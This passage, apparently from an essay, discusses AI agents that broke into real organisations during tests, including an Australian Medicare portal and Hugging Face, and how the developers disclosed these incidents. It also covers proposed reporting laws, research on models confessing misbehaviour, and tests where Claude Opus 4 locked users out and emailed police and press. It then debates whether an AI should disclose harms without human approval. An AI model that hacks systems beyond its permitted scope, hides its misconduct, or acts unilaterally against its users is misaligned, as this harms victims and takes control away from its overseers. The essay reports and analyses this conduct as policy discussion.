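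Meanwhile, the portal was still vulnerable. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* (2026) reports that Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, later said AI had cut the time between detecting a vulnerability and exploiting it from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. If his figure is roughly right, 29 days was a long time to leave the agency unaware. The agency's own systems had missed the break-in, a failure the government set out to investigate, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), so only OpenAI could have warned the agency. Hugging Face depended less on OpenAI in July. It had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own models were the attackers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*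 (2026).

OpenAI had some defence. Its review found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records, and Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, later called the direct consequences minor. The contents of its email were also adequate, since it described the vulnerability and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But OpenAI sent the email to an address for tip-offs from the public, which a company would not do if it wanted someone to know urgently.

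#### OpenAI's explanation to parliament

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. "Our response here was not good enough," he said (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). He said the company had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". English hospitals already have to report what they know at the time.

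Kwon gave two explanations for the delay and the choice of address. Staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact technical people, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* (2026). The company had also been trying to work out what standard to apply, he said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* (2026). This resembles a crew that stays silent while it decides whether to disclose a harm.

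OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in early September and did not mention the breach. Kwon told the inquiry that Altman had not known about it, although others in the company had. If so, Altman was not hiding anything from Marles, and the criticism should fall on whoever should have told Altman. Disclosure is poorly arranged when the people who have the information are not the people who talk to the victim, and neither group can be sure what the other knows.

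OpenAI then changed its practice. Kwon said it now notifies those affected before it fully understands an incident and monitors training in real time, and that these changes had allowed it to alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. OpenAI is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. One quick notification is encouraging but limited evidence, especially because the company was about to face a parliamentary inquiry.

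On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The announcement came about three months or more after the earliest tests, but the length of any delay in disclosure depends on when Anthropic's staff found out. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for breaches of Australian government sites and told the inquiry that it had found none.

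#### Rules for disclosure

Both companies told the inquiry that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify the authorities, and that they would welcome a law on the matter. They may mean it, since a clear rule would spare them criticism for guessing wrong. But it is also easy to support a law before anyone has written it or set the penalties.

On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One asks it to "consider" compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for not notifying it quickly. Another recommendation suggests a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm that reasonable steps would have stopped, according to Information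 Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

A harsh offence of failing to prevent harm could discourage companies from disclosing it, because a company that promptly reports its agent's crime may be supplying the evidence for its own prosecution. The government seems aware of this, since HeadTopics says companies that report in time are expected to get some protection from penalties. But too much protection could let a careless company gain immunity just by reporting the crime.

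The government also delayed and limited what it disclosed. Its staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready, and the public heard about it two weeks after the agency received the email. Some of that delay was sensible, because announcing a vulnerability before repairing it invites other attackers. The government later published the review's recommendations without its findings, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. That may be justified, but Australians have to take it on trust, as the government had to with OpenAI's account of its investigation.

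METR, a research organisation that helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, has proposed a partial remedy. The Decoder reports that it wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. Victims likewise need to know quickly that something happened, but can wait longer for a reliable explanation.

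### AI systems that report misconduct

OpenAI might have known about the Medicare breach on the day it happened if the agent had reported it. Researchers at the company had already tried to train models to make such reports. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues had a version of GPT-5 write a separate "confession" after its answer, stating whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault did not reduce the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4 per cent of cases on average.

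Like protection for companies that report in time, the method reduces the punishment for confessing. It would probably stop working if developers punished models for what they confessed. A model can also confess only to something it recognises as wrong. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem not to have thought of telling anyone. If the ship's AI likewise never thought of telling the crew between days 2 and 5, it would have had nothing to confess on day 4.

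Models sometimes report people without being asked. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it disclosed that in tests the model had sometimes locked users out of computer systems or emailed the press and the police when it had evidence of serious wrongdoing, the tools to act and an instruction to show initiative. Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, then tested models from several developers in staged scenarios involving crimes and other misconduct. How often models told outsiders varied widely between model families. They did so more often when the instructions urged them to act morally, and less often when the task was more complicated or they had other obvious things to do. Whether a victim learns the truth should not depend so much on the AI's other work.

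#### Whether an AI should decide alone

There are serious arguments for letting an AI disclose a harm to outsiders without human approval. It may be the only witness, as the ship's AI was on day 4. It has no salary or career to protect, and it can pass on a warning within seconds. If the humans in charge are hiding the harm, a rule that the AI may report only to them helps them keep it hidden.

The main reason against having an AI disclose a harm is the risk of false accusations. Suppose an AI handles a million tasks, of which 100 involve serious wrongdoing, and it judges 99 per cent of all cases correctly. It will report 99 of the 100 wrongdoers, along with 9,999 people who did nothing wrong, so only about one report in a hundred will be true. A human employee who sees one suspicious file in a career does not create this problem. The AI may also lack context that would clear the accused,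 and someone could forge evidence to provoke a report. The agent that publicly accused Ash of stealing credentials was wrong about its main fact.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude to report rogue behaviour by itself or other AIs to the people it works for, even if they have not asked. Anthropic accepts that telling outsiders about severe human misconduct could in principle be right once Claude has exhausted other options. For now, though, it wants Claude to basically rule out unauthorised whistleblowing, because it does not think Claude's judgement is good enough yet and society has made no arrangements for such reports.

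Under these rules, the AI on the ship should have told the crew about the fault on day 2. If the crew votes on day 10 to keep the deaths secret, the rules don't permit the AI to disclose them on its own, which is harder to accept. False accusation is less of a concern here, because the crew accepted that the unit was faulty when they stopped it. But a permission broad enough to cover this AI would also cover AIs with much worse evidence, and people can't yet reliably tell them apart in advance.

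Before the voyage, the shipping company could set up the AI to automatically send a safety authority a record of every fault and every death in the medical bay. Then, if there was something to hide, neither the crew nor the AI would have to choose whether to disclose it. The authority would need enough staff to read the records, unlike the inbox in Canberra.

Without such an arrangement, the AI could still refuse to take part in a lie. If the crew had told it to say that a man's heart had failed, and his widow asked it how he had died, it could decline to answer and tell her whom else to ask. She would probably guess that something was wrong.
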